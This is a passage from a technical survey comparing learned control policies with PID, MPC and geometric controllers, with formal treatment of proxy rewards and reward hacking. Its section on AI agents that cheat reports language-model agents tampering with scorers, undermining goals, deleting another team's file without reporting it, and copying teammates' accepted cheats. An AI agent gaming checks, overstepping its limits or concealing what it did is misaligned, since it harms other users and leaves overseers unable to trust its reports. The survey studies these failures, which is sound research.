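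Changing λ made a large difference, but adding past readings made almost none. In principle, memory should remove the bias, because two successive readings and the action between them reveal the average value of z over that step. Gözel concludes that the networks had this information but did not learn to use it. The test of memory was not ideal, because the networks received past readings without past actions, so exploration noise partly hid z during training. In an earlier implementation, networks with past readings did reach the best memoryless cost at λ = 0.9, and Gözel has not found out why the results differ. Networks with a learned internal memory remain untested.

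Another possible explanation for the failure at λ = 0.9 was that the learner's exploration faded during training. Keeping the exploration variance fixed at 0.09 did not prevent the failure, though Gözel had predicted that it would. All five runs left the good policy and finished with costs between 0.344 and 0.360. With the same exploration and λ = 0.99, four of five runs stayed near the best memoryless cost. In three of the failed runs, the gain rose and then collapsed to about zero, which the theory does not explain.

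No PPO run, with or without past readings, had a cost below 0.2196. The networks with 32 readings had enough information to do better than any memoryless policy, and the LQG policy shows that a cost of 0.1989 was possible.

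## How do learned policies compare with PID and model predictive control in practice?

Learned policies often beat PID controllers and hand-tuned baselines on the objective the experimenter measures. Their lead usually shrinks, and sometimes reverses, against a model-based controller tuned with equal care. Whether a learned policy keeps its lead when the plant changes depends largely on whether its training included that kind of change.

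### Tracking a path with a drone

*Leveling the Playing Field* (Kunapuli, Welde and colleagues, 2025) compares reinforcement learning with geometric control, a standard classical design for quadrotors (drones with four rotors). A geometric controller has one proportional-derivative loop for position and another for orientation, plus feedforward terms that account for the target's upcoming motion.

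Earlier comparisons could favour the learned policy by giving it an advantage in the objective used for tuning, practice on the relevant task, or information about the target's future path. The survey by Kunapuli and colleagues includes four papers that tested a learned policy against a geometric controller. In all four, the researchers optimised only the learned policy for the task's objective.

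Their own simulated test removes these differences. A drone starts slightly off course and has to follow smooth, looping curves. Both controllers receive the drone's position, orientation and velocities, along with the next ten target points. PPO trained the policy for 200 million steps, and an automatic search tuned the geometric controller's eight gains using the same curves and reward. The table shows averages over 1,000 trials for a drone with a rigid arm whose tip has to follow the curve.

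| Controller | Reward (maximum 15) | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | 13.62 | 0.117 m |
| Geometric, tuned by hand | 13.49 | 0.167 m |
| Geometric, optimised for hovering | 13.70 | 0.153 m |
| Geometric, optimised for the curves | 13.79 | 0.136 m |

The learned policy has lower position error and higher reward than the hand-tuned baseline. Optimising the baseline narrows the learned policy's lead in position error from 5 centimetres to 2 and gives the baseline the higher reward. Removing the future target points has a larger effect, raising the learned policy's position error to 40.6 centimetres.

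In experiments by Kunapuli and colleagues, geometric control earned more reward than the learned policy on a drone with an arm, but less on a plain quadrotor (13.45 against 14.20). Their conclusion that geometric control does better on the reward therefore holds only for the drone with the arm.

The learned policy recovers faster from a disturbance but settles slightly off target, as learned controllers often do, while the geometric controller's error goes to zero. Speed matters most when the drone has to catch a thrown ball. With 1.09 seconds to reach the ball, the learned policy caught every ball and the geometric controller caught 37%. With 1.99 seconds, the learned policy caught 99% and the geometric controller caught 97%.

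Tuning can also change how classical controllers rank. Dao, Nguyen and Le (2026), in *How Tuning, Reference Preview, Actuator Modeling, and Fallback Policies Change Quadrotor Controller Comparisons*, tried 12 settings for each of four designs, none of them learned. Sliding-mode control, a nonlinear design, had the largest average error before tuning (1.105 metres) and the smallest afterwards (0.115 metres), ahead of PID, LQR and model predictive control. On a fresh set of simulated flights, however, its lead over PID almost disappeared when the search range for one of its gains matched the range for the others.

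Model predictive control (MPC) is especially easy to put at an unfair disadvantage in a comparison. In the same study, giving it the target's future path reduced its error from 0.370 to 0.268 metres. MPC also has to compute each command in time. Dao and colleagues measured the computing delays of four MPC versions on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer, and added them to the simulation. With these delays, all four lost control after a sudden change of target, which they had handled when commands arrived instantly. Limiting the solver to 100 iterations per step prevented the failures.

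### Racing

In drone racing, the goal is to fly through a series of gates as fast as possible without crashing. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned policy with two forms of MPC. One follows a time-optimal trajectory that a planner computed in advance. The other, contouring control, follows a simpler reference path and chooses its speed along that path during the flight. All three designs started from the same basic model of the drone, but the policy also trained on random variations in thrust and drag. The table gives average lap times and success rates.

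| Controller | Basic simulator | Realistic simulator | Real drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPC, planned trajectory | 4.92 s, 44% | 0% | 0% |
| MPC, contouring control | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.54 s, 50% |
| Learned policy | 5.14 s, 100% | 5.26 s, 100% | 5.35 s, 85% |

MPC was faster in the basic simulator, which used the shared drone model but added a control delay and random variations in thrust and drag. The learned policy was more reliable everywhere. MPC could fly the real track reliably only at reduced speed. With its maximum thrust reduced, the trajectory-following version completed every run but took 6.12 seconds.

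Song and colleagues then tested whether learning was the better optimiser by training a policy on the same trajectory-following cost as MPC. MPC achieved the lower cost in both simulators. The successful policy's advantage therefore came from its objective. It was rewarded for progress through the gates, so it could leave more room at the edges of a gate when that was safer, which an MPC following a planned trajectory could not do.

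*MPCC++* (2024) closed the gap a year later with a better MPC formulation, as we would expect if the objective explains the gap. It replaces the reference path with a tunnel through the gates, within which the controller can choose its line. An automatic search tuned eight parameters using simulated lap times, and the designers fitted a correction for aerodynamic forces to flight data from the same track. On the real drone, the controller averaged 5.38 seconds and completed every run.

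The tunnel seems to account for most of the improvement. With the same automatic tuning but no tunnel, contouring control completed only 59% of its real runs. With the tunnel but no aerodynamic correction, the controller still completed all of them, in 5.41 seconds. The comparison with the learned policy is less direct, because the paper reuses results that Song and colleagues had already published. MPC also had information from the flight data that the earlier policy lacked.

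Reviews still disagree about how learned policies compare with MPC. *Race to Recovery* (2026) describes reinforcement learning as having overtaken MPC at the limit of handling. Two of its main examples, a simulated racing car and the drone system Swift, are victories over human competitors, so they do not show whether learning outperforms MPC. *Improving Drone Racing Performance Through Iterative Learning MPC* (2025) rates contouring control and MPCC++ as more consistent than learned policies in real flights, with comparable lap times. The evidence from the real drone fits the second view better, at least on that track.

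### Heating a building

Building temperatures change slowly, so an MPC has plenty of time to compute, and weather forecasts are valuable. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, tested controllers on a detailed simulation of a house in Brussels with a heat pump and underfloor heating. The controller sets the heat pump's power every 15 minutes. The objective combines energy use with discomfort, measured in kelvin-hours. One kelvin-hour is one degree outside the comfort range for one hour.

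The controllers had different information. A PI controller tracked a temperature just above the lower comfort limit and had no forecasts. The learned policies received the current temperature and forecasts for five points in time up to 12 hours ahead, but no earlier readings. MPC received exact forecasts for the next 24 hours, including the heat occupants would give off, and used a filter to estimate hidden temperatures such as the floor's.

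The researchers chose training settings for two learning algorithms, soft actor-critic (SAC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), with a 128-trial search for each. For MPC, they fitted a thermal model to two weeks of data. The table shows averages over three two-week tests, at the highest comfort weight in the main comparison. The last column uses that weight to combine energy and discomfort.

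| Controller | Energy (kWh/m²) | Discomfort (K·h) | Combined cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| PI | 2.50 | 59.1 | 238 |
| MPC | 2.16 | 6.5 | 117 |
| SAC | 2.11 | 13.1 | 127 |
| DDPG | 2.13 | 14.3 | 131 |

Both learned policies easily beat the PI controller, but much of that advantage comes from the forecasts. About half of the PI controller's discomfort fell in the two hours after the comfort range changed, because it could not start heating early. MPC beat the learned policies by 9% and 12% on the combined cost, which its extra information may also explain. MPC did better in the two cold tests, and SAC did better in the mildest one.

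The designer's choice of comfort weight mattered more than the choice of algorithm. At the weight in the table, the three optimising controllers differed by about 2% in energy use. Raising the weight fifty-fold increased SAC's energy use by 47%. Liebeskind and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why earlier studies of buildings rank the methods differently, since each study expressed comfort in only one way for each method.

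*Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results from a field test that ran each kind of controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. Both controllers measured the indoor temperature and the power used for heating, received the same types of weather forecast and adjusted the thermostat's setpoint every hour. Their thermal models had the same simple form, but MPC kept its model fixed, while the learning controller updated its model and its internal costs every night.

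Compared with a constant setpoint, MPC saved 18.1% of the heat pump's energy (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 30.9%) and the learning controller saved 20.9% (2.6% to 38.3%). The intervals overlap almost completely. The learning controller kept the house cooler, which probably accounts for some of its saving, and the occupants reported discomfort three times.

Learning's clearer advantage was in labour. Mulayim and colleagues estimate that a new installation would take six days of work with learning and nine with MPC, including four days for sensors and commissioning in both cases.

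### Power electronics

Power converters need much faster control decisions than houses do, which favours controllers that need little calculation. *Model-Free DRL Control for Power Inverters* (2026) reports that after a sudden change in a resistive load, an inverter's output overshot by 0.84% with the learned controller, 2.11% with a PI controller and 4.69% with a form of MPC that chooses among a finite set of switch positions.

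Learned controllers can do worse on measures other than overshoot, such as steady-state accuracy in Weber and colleagues' electric motor test.

### When the plant changes

Kunapuli and colleagues tested their plain quadrotor controllers under two kinds of change. In one, they varied the quadrotor's mass, moments of inertia and thrust within a 20% range. Without training on such variations, the learned policy's reward fell from 14.20 to 13.35 and the geometric controller's from 13.45 to 12.01. Training on them raised the learned policy's reward to 13.56 but the geometric controller's to only 12.16, probably because the geometric controller has just eight gains to adjust.

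The other change added realistic motors, which take time to change speed and have limited thrust.

| Controller | Reward with realistic motors | Position error |
|---|---|---|
| Learned, trained on ideal motors | 2.94 | 0.86 m |
| Learned, trained on realistic motors | 13.05 | 0.16 m |
| Geometric, tuned on ideal motors | 12.71 | 0.23 m |
| Geometric, tuned on realistic motors | 12.60 | 0.18 m |

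Here the policy trained on ideal motors failed almost completely. Kunapuli and colleagues think it had learned to switch abruptly between extreme commands, which real motors cannot follow. The geometric controller performed almost as well as before, although its design also ignores motor lag. Once the simulator included the motors, the learned policy again performed slightly better than the geometric controller.

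A policy that fails in this way usually cannot correct itself in use. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (2026) notes that learned flight controllers are typically trained in advance and then stay fixed. Such a policy can respond to an unfamiliar plant only through its memory of recent observations, so how well it responds depends on the form of that memory.

### A memory built from sums and differences

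A PID controller summarises history with one sum and one difference. Char and Schneider (2023), in *PID-Inspired Inductive Biases for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Control Tasks*, tested whether learned policies do better with a similarly simple memory. More flexible memories can extract more information from the history, but they can also fit quirks of the simulator that the real plant lacks.

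Char and Schneider propose two designs. The PID encoder computes the error, its running sum and its latest change for each quantity the controller has to track, and passes them to a neural network. The generalised PID encoder also works for tasks without a setpoint. At each step, it forms learned combinations of the last observation, action and reward, and the change in the observation. Six units called heads then combine these over time.

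One of the six heads sums its inputs over time. Three take exponentially weighted averages, which favour recent steps, and two use attention, the transformer mechanism that learns which past steps to weight most. Exponential averaging and attention both produce weighted averages, so neither can reproduce a running sum.

They compared these encoders with a transformer, a gated recurrent unit (GRU), and a tuned PID controller. In the tracking tests, all the learned policies used SAC and had the same observations, so only the memory differed. The simplest task is to push a mass on a spring to a target position. A harder version has two masses joined by springs, with a separate force on each. The masses, springs and dampers vary between runs, and the controller does not observe their values.

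The table shows results from tests on a plant that differed from the one used in training. In each test environment, the worst average result scores 0 and the best scores 100, counting results from policies trained in that environment.

| Test | PID | GRU | Transformer | PID encoder | Generalised encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mass, no variation in training | 37 | 0 | 54 | 35 | 30 |
| One mass, small variation in training | 44 | 88 | 81 | 53 | 68 |
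| Two masses, no variation in training | 64 | 0 | 60 | 79 | 64 |
| Two masses, small variation in training | 70 | 39 | 74 | 89 | 90 |
| Tokamak, pressure | 89 | 41 | 40 | 0 | 55 |
| Tokamak, pressure and rotation | 84 | 40 | 33 | 0 | 51 |

The new encoders matched or beat every other method with two masses, but the transformer handled the change better with one. The evidence for a simpler memory therefore comes from the harder two-mass system. The generalised encoder also did best in a navigation task where the policy trained without friction and then had to cross a surface with friction.

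The last two rows concern a tokamak, a ring-shaped machine that confines hot plasma with magnetic fields for nuclear fusion. The controller adjusts beams of particles that heat the plasma and push it round the ring. It has to hold the ratio of plasma pressure to magnetic pressure at a target and, in the second version of the task, the plasma's rotation speed too. Char and Schneider trained the policies on a simulator that was based on simple equations and ignored sudden losses of confinement. They then tested the policies on a more realistic simulator, built from data from the DIII-D tokamak in San Diego, as a stand-in for the real machine.

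PID was clearly the most robust. The generalised encoder came second, well ahead of the GRU and the transformer, and the PID encoder came last. For the pressure task, the PID encoder gives its network the same three numbers that a PID controller uses, so PID's robustness cannot come from those inputs alone. It probably also comes from having only three gains, which leaves little room to fit the simulator's errors. When the learned policies trained on the realistic simulator instead, they scored between 98 and 100 on pressure, equal to or slightly above PID's 98.

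PID needs an error to act on, so the standard way to control the shape of a tokamak plasma is to reconstruct the shape from magnetic measurements, then pass the errors to PID-based controllers. *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) proposes a single learned policy that maps raw magnetic readings directly to actuator commands. This would remove the reconstruction step and the need to retune PID gains for each plasma shape. PID alone is therefore not always the natural comparison for a learned policy in a tokamak.

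Char and Schneider also tested policies outside tracking tasks, on four simulated walking robots, hiding either the positions or the velocities. They scaled the scores so that a policy without memory gets 0 and a policy that sees everything gets 100. The generalised encoder averaged 63.2, compared with 36.5 for the best earlier method. The gain varied by task. The score on the Walker robot with velocities hidden rose from 29 to 97, but the score on HalfCheetah with only velocities visible fell from 59 to 20 because training was unstable in some runs.

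Attention appears to have caused that instability, since it disappeared when the attention heads were removed. Across the walking tasks, replacing the attention heads with more exponential averaging raised the average score by 11%, whereas using only attention heads lowered it by 39%. In the two-mass task, using only attention heads lowered the score by 55%. The attention heads in the walking tasks had mostly learned to approximate exponential averaging, and did so poorly. But in the one-mass task, removing the attention heads lowered the score by 8%.

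Char and Schneider do not expect their encoder to suit tasks that depend on remembering a particular event, such as picking up a key. They warn that more complex plants may need a more flexible memory. They did not test the encoder on images.

Other research on memory supports the first of these limits. Tianwei Ni and colleagues reported in 2023 that transformers could learn to recall an observation from 1,500 steps earlier, which a running average would have lost. The networks in Gözel's experiments did not learn to use the history they were given, so supplying it is not enough by itself.

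### Combining the two

Learning can also tune a classical controller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning-Aided Frequency Control of LCC-S Resonant Converters* (2025) uses the learning algorithm TD3 to set the two gains of a PI controller for wireless power transfer. Over 500 simulated episodes, the proportional gain fell from 5.28 to 0.055 and the integral gain rose from 0.05 to 13. The resulting controller overshot less than one tuned by DDPG, another learning algorithm, but this comparison does not show that either algorithm beats conventional tuning. Because the result is still a PI controller, an engineer can check its stability margins in the usual way.

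Another approach keeps the classical controller running and adds a learned correction to its action. Tobias Johannink and colleagues called this residual reinforcement learning and used it for robotic assembly. In the heated room without noise, the action could be u = −0.5x + r, where r is a neural network's output. If the designer limits r to 0.2 degrees in either direction, the deviation eventually stays within 0.4 degrees, whatever the network outputs. The limit also restricts how much the network can improve on the original controller.

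The learning controller in Mulayim and colleagues' house is a third kind of hybrid. It plans like MPC but learns the planner's thermal model and cost weights from data. Its starting values came from imitating the house's existing controller, a step meant to make the first days safe. One of the three complaints still came in that early period, while the controller was adapting.

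## Does maximising the reward deliver what the designer wanted?

A policy that maximises its reward delivers what the designer wanted only if the reward ranks the available policies as the designer would. If it doesn't, even an exact model and a perfect optimiser can't correct the mismatch. Rewards computed from sensor readings can fail in other ways too, so we assume for now that the reward depends on the true state and that any failure comes from what it rewards.

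### A room that stays cold

Take a room that leaks heat and also loses 1 degree at every step:

x′ = 0.9x + u − 1

where x is the deviation from the setpoint and u is the heater's power. The designer asks for the lowest long-run average of x² + 100u². The policy observes x exactly and uses the correct model.

At a constant power u, the room settles at x = 10(u − 1), and the cost per step is 100(u − 1)² + 100u². The cost is lowest, at 50, when u = 0.5, which leaves the room permanently 5 degrees too cold. Holding the setpoint takes u = 1 and gives a cost of 100, the same as switching the heater off and letting the room settle 10 degrees too cold. Varying the power doesn't help, because the plant is linear and the cost is convex, so replacing a varying temperature and power with their long-run averages never raises the cost.

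The system is working as specified. With an effort weight of 100, the reward penalises one unit of heating as much as a deviation of 10 degrees, so the policy that maximises reward heats less and leaves the room cold. With an effort weight of 1, the best power is 0.99 and the shortfall is only 0.1 degrees.

In the earlier example, the LQG policy settled 3 degrees too cold when someone left a door ajar because its model did not include lasting disturbances. Adding integral action fixed this. Here the policy already has information about the heat loss, so more memory would not change its behaviour.

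The shortfall arises because holding the setpoint takes constant heating, and a colder leaky room needs less heating. In a room without the leak, x′ = x + u − 1, the heater has to average 1 whatever the weight, or the temperature drifts, so keeping the room colder does not reduce the heating needed. In the leaky room, discounting makes the shortfall worse because the warmth that heating leaves for later steps counts for less. With γ = 0.9 and a weight of 100, the room ends up 6.8 degrees too cold.

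The designer could instead penalise (u − 1)², the heater's departure from the power that holds the setpoint. The best policy then brings the room to the setpoint however large the penalty's weight is. Penalising the accumulated error, as Stengel did, also works, because a permanent shortfall would then incur an unlimited penalty.

### The same remedy in a learned policy

Wang, Zheng and Lin (2024) added accumulated error to the reward of a learned policy in *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards*. In one of their simulations, a car must stay a safe distance behind another car moving at constant speed. The quadratic reward penalises the spacing error, the control command and changes in acceleration. They trained policies with DDPG and calculated the optimum numerically.

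| Reward | Method | Final spacing error |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | Numerical optimum | Under 0.000001 m |
| Quadratic | Learned | 0.27 m |
| Quadratic plus accumulated error | Learned, two versions | 0.007 m and 0.009 m |
| Absolute value | Learned | 0.003 m |

The learned policy's error under the quadratic reward has a different cause from the similar error in the cold room. Keeping the right distance behind a car at constant speed takes no control effort, so the reward involves no trade-off between error and effort, and its true optimum has almost no error. The learner stopped short of that optimum. An error of 0.27 metres adds only about 0.0001 to the penalty at each step, or 0.06 over a 600-step run with a total penalty of 9.24, so removing it would improve the reward very little.

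An absolute-value penalty is about 56 times as large for the same error. It made the learned policy more accurate, but it also made the car's acceleration change abruptly. Adding the accumulated error to the quadratic reward reduced the spacing error without such large jumps in acceleration. Summing errors from the start of each run slowed training and sometimes kept it from converging, so one version starts the sum after 125 steps and the other gives later errors more weight.

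Weber and colleagues built an integrator into the policy, whereas Wang and colleagues changed only the reward. Wang's policy still responds only to the current spacing error, speed difference and acceleration, so it probably could not cancel a hidden, lasting disturbance.

### Cost weights as design knobs

A control engineer who found the room 5 degrees too cold would change the weight and compute the policy again.

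| Effort weight | Heater power | Shortfall | Feedback gain K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.50 | 5.0 degrees | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.9 degrees | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.1 degrees | 0.54 |

The gain K sets how strongly the heater responds to a change in temperature. Lowering the weight from 100 to 1 nearly removes the shortfall but makes the gain 14 times as large, so a noisy thermometer would disturb the heater much more. No weight provides both a warm room and a steady heater, so an engineer who wanted both would change the form of the penalty. A penalty of 100(u − 1)² keeps the gain at 0.04 and removes the shortfall.

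An engineer who works this way uses the weights to find a good controller, and does not have to believe that a unit of heating is really as bad as 10 degrees of cold. Recht (2026), in *At least it's an ethos?*, similarly describes optimal control as scaffolding for engineering design. An engineer tuning several PID loops at once would rather adjust the weights Q and R than a few dozen gains with no clear relation to one another. Recht calls this a local framework, which helps an engineer make sense of many possible designs but does not replace testing. In Recht's view, robustness comes from engineering expertise and years of simulation and pilot programmes.

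In Liebeskind and colleagues' study of the Brussels house, the weight on comfort affected energy use more than the choice of algorithm did.

### The reward as the goal

Other designers treat the reward as the goal itself and optimise it as hard as they can. Recht describes the most ambitious version of this view, in which good decisions under uncertainty need only the right cost function and proper Bayesian updating. He objects that realistic problems are too hard to solve exactly, so nobody can be sure what the optimiser is doing.

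An engineer who adjusts the weights only needs a cost function that eventually leads to one acceptable design, but when the cost function is itself the goal, even a perfect optimiser needs it to rank correctly every policy it might find, including policies nobody has thought of. Anything the designer leaves out has a weight of zero, so the optimiser will sacrifice any amount of it for a tiny gain in reward.

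Stability margins are one example of something a designer may want that the LQG cost doesn't include. On Doyle's plant, the exact optimum was even more fragile than the policy from Venkataraman and Seiler's incomplete search, which had a higher LQG cost, so optimising that cost more fully made the controller less robust.

Optimising a reward hard can still work well when the reward is close to the real aim, as it did when Song and colleagues rewarded a racing drone for progress through the gates. Inspection reveals some faults, such as a room that is 5 degrees too cold, but an engineer will notice a tiny stability margin only by testing for it.

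### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

A proxy reward is the reward the designer trains a policy on, as opposed to the outcome they care about. Suppose the designer's real cost in the leaky room is x² + u², but the policy minimises x² + 100u². The table compares five constant heater powers.

| Heater power | Deviation | Proxy cost | Designer's cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | −7.5 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
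| 0.5 | −5 | 50 | 25.3 |
| 0.75 | −2.5 | 62.5 | 6.8 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 1 |

Joar Skalse and colleagues formally defined reward hacking in 2022, and *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates their definition. A proxy reward and a true reward are hackable, relative to a set of policies, if one policy in the set has a higher proxy return but a lower true return than another. Otherwise they are unhackable, and switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy return never lowers the true return.

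The proxy in the table is hackable because reducing the power from 1 to 0.5 halves the proxy cost but raises the designer's cost from 1 to 25. This involves no loophole or deception. If the heater could supply at most 0.5, both costs would fall as the power rose, and the same proxy would be unhackable.

A proxy can also be unhackable because it is vague. Suppose a proxy gives a reward of 1 at every step when the room is less than 6 degrees from the setpoint, and 0 otherwise. It never reverses the designer's ranking of the five powers. But it gives the same score to powers of 0.5, 0.75 and 1, so maximising it may leave the room 5 degrees too cold.

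Skalse and colleagues proved that almost no useful proxies are unhackable when the set of policies is broad. Their theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and a policy set that contains an open set. An open set includes, along with each of its policies, every policy with slightly different action probabilities. Under these assumptions, two rewards that are unhackable with respect to each other must rank all policies identically, unless one gives every policy the same return.

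*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* gives a geometric explanation. For each reward, one direction of change in the action probabilities raises the return fastest. If these directions differ for the two rewards, a small change in some other direction raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree at every policy, the two rewards rank all policies identically.

When there are more policies to choose from, the 6-degree proxy can score a much worse policy above a better one. A policy that keeps the room 5.9 degrees too cold scores 1 at every step, although the designer's cost is 35 per step. Another policy holds the setpoint, but in every 100 steps it switches the heater off for nine, just long enough to cross the 6-degree limit once, and then reheats the room in one step. Its average score is 0.99, although the designer's cost is only 3 per step.

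For finite policy sets, Skalse and colleagues proved a more encouraging result. Whatever the true reward, some unhackable proxy distinguishes between policies without ranking them all exactly as the true reward does. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* corrects this theorem by adding the missing condition that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on a single line. A policy's visit counts are the expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state. If the visit counts do all lie on a line, each return rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant along it, so two rewards that distinguish between the policies must rank them either identically or in reverse. The visit counts of just two policies always lie on a line. The paper describes the omission as a minor oversight.

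The corrected theorem guarantees that a suitable proxy exists, but the proxy that a designer has written down may still be hackable.

An imperfect simulator can cause the same kind of reversal even if the reward is correct. The 2026 paper proves that broad policy sets contain a pair of policies where one has the higher return in the simulator and the other has the higher return in reality, unless the simulator and the real plant rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same return. For finite policy sets, conditions like those in the corrected theorem do not guarantee that a safe alternative exists.

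### Proxies that are only correlated with the goal

The definition from Skalse and colleagues counts any reversal, even between two policies that nobody would use. Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues instead compare the optimised policy with a reference policy, such as the controller already in use. They require the proxy to be positively correlated with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They define reward hacking as the case where optimising such a proxy gives a lower true reward than the reference policy.

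Suppose the proxy x² + 100u² meets the correlation requirement in the leaky room. If the old thermostat supplied a power of 1, switching to 0.5 counts as reward hacking, because the designer's cost rises from 1 to 25. If it supplied 0.25, switching to 0.5 is an improvement, although the result is still far from what the designer wants.

Laidlaw and colleagues' remedy, occupancy-regularised policy optimisation (ORPO), penalises the new policy for visiting states and actions in different proportions from the reference policy. The penalty is larger when the correlation is weaker. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, go further and maximise the return under the worst reward that has the assumed correlation r with the proxy. Measured in standard deviations of the true reward under the reference policy, the improvement over that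 policy is at least

r m − √(1 − r²) · √(χ² − m²)

Here m is the gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations under the reference policy, and χ² measures how much the two policies differ in the situations they visit. If the new policy spends all its time in a fraction f of the situations that the reference policy visits, χ² is 1/f − 1. The table gives the guaranteed change in true reward for a policy that raises the proxy by one standard deviation.

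| Share of the reference policy's situations used | χ² | Correlation 0.9 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 1 | +0.90 | +0.50 |
| One third | 2 | +0.46 | −0.37 |
| One sixth | 5 | +0.03 | −1.23 |

The same gain in proxy reward is therefore less reliable the further the policy moves from familiar behaviour to achieve it. When the bound is negative, the correlation can't rule out a fall in the true reward, but the true reward won't necessarily fall.

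On five simulated tasks, Liu and colleagues found that their method had better worst-case returns than ORPO. It also had higher average returns over a wide range of correlations, with less variation. But a designer has to choose a value for r, and estimating it requires some information about the true reward, perhaps from people's ratings of the reference policy's behaviour.

The guarantee does not cover policies that enter situations the reference policy never visits. The correlation carries no information about rewards there, so those rewards could be arbitrarily bad. For example, if the old thermostat never let the room get more than a degree too cold, the theorem does not cover a policy that settles 5 degrees too cold.

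### What a simple controller class buys

Removing policies from a set can remove reversals but cannot create them, so a restricted class of controllers is at least as safe as the larger set that contains it. A PID controller has only three adjustable gains. In a plant with 100 states and two actions, a policy that chooses actions from the current state has 100 adjustable probabilities. Three gains can't reproduce every small change in those probabilities, so the impossibility theorem does not apply. If the engineer chooses from a finite list of gain settings, the existence theorem usually applies, but it doesn't establish whether a particular proxy is safe.

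In the leaky room, using a simple controller does not by itself prevent the problem caused by the effort weight of 100. The proportional controller u = −kx has one adjustable number, k, and tuning it to the proxy gives k = 0.1. The heater then runs at 0.5 and the room settles 5 degrees too cold, exactly as under the best unrestricted policy.

A proportional-integral controller has two adjustable numbers, and any values that stabilise the room bring it to the setpoint. The badly chosen reward weight can then affect only how the room gets there. This is because the integrator builds the designer's target into the controller, so the target no longer depends on the reward.

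A small class of controllers is a less dependable safeguard for properties that its structure does not guarantee. For example, limiting the controller's memory did not reliably make it robust in Venkataraman and Seiler's aircraft model. Restricting the class can also reduce performance. When time was short, Kunapuli and colleagues' eight-gain drone controller missed most of the thrown balls, while the neural network caught them all.

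### AI agents that cheat

Developers often train language-model agents by reinforcement learning with automated checks, such as software tests, but passing a check is only a proxy for doing the task properly. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published tests of how often such agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

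The estimates are imprecise because the test repeats each variant of a scenario only five times. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between the best and worst models is much larger than this uncertainty.

Cheating in these tests includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one case, an agent asked to free up space in a shared cache deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, then finished without reporting the deletion.

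These results do not show that a training reward caused the cheating. NIST, the US standards agency, uses "reward hacking" to mean a training problem in which a model learns unintended solutions that earn a high reward. Gray Swan uses the term for an agent's behaviour in a test. An agent could delete the file because training rewarded such shortcuts, because it misunderstood who owned the file, or because it failed to check.

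Seeing other agents cheat can also make an agent cheat more often. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated 94% of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat that had been accepted. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled as rejected.

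The effect also carried over to a new problem with no record of teammates' work. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record. Vaid changed what the agents saw but not their training, so differences in training reward cannot explain the gap. Past training may still explain why the models were so ready to copy.

To test the reward's role directly, researchers have to vary the training. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes an Anthropic experiment that comes closer to doing this. The researchers first told a model about ways to manipulate its rewards, and the model then learned to cheat while training on real coding tasks. Both the reward and this information may have contributed to the cheating.

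A model can be shaped by reward without pursuing reward. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of a game-playing program rewarded for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The program learned to run to the right rather than to look for the coin. Both strategies produced the same behaviour and earned the same reward during training, and they would differ only on a level where the coin was somewhere else.

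Developers with access to a model's training can also struggle to explain its behaviour. Anthropic could not find a single root cause for the biased reasoning behind cybersecurity incidents involving its models in 2026. It found less of this reasoning in newer models and suspects that changes to their training environments reduced it.

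## What happens when the reward depends on what sensors or overseers can see?

If the reward depends on a sensor reading, a policy can sometimes earn more reward by changing the reading than by changing the plant. The same can happen when the reward depends on the judgement of a person who sees only part of the result. Classical feedback controllers also correct the measured error even when the measurement is wrong, but they do not search for ways to distort the measurement.

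### A candle beside the thermostat

Suppose a candle next to a thermostat warms its thermometer by 5 degrees. A proportional-integral controller with a setpoint of 20 degrees brings the reading to 20, so the room settles at 15. William Powers built a theory of behaviour on this property of feedback in *Behavior: The Control of Perception* (1973). He argued that people and animals act to control what they perceive, as a thermostat controls its thermometer reading.

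More memory may not help. Take the leaky room again, x′ = 0.9x + u − 1. With the candle, the thermometer reads y = x + 5, and substituting this gives

y′ = 0.9y + u − 0.5

A room that has no candle and loses half as much heat would give exactly the same readings. So a controller that has to learn the heat loss from its readings can't distinguish a candle from a milder night, however many readings it stores.

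### A lamp that the policy controls

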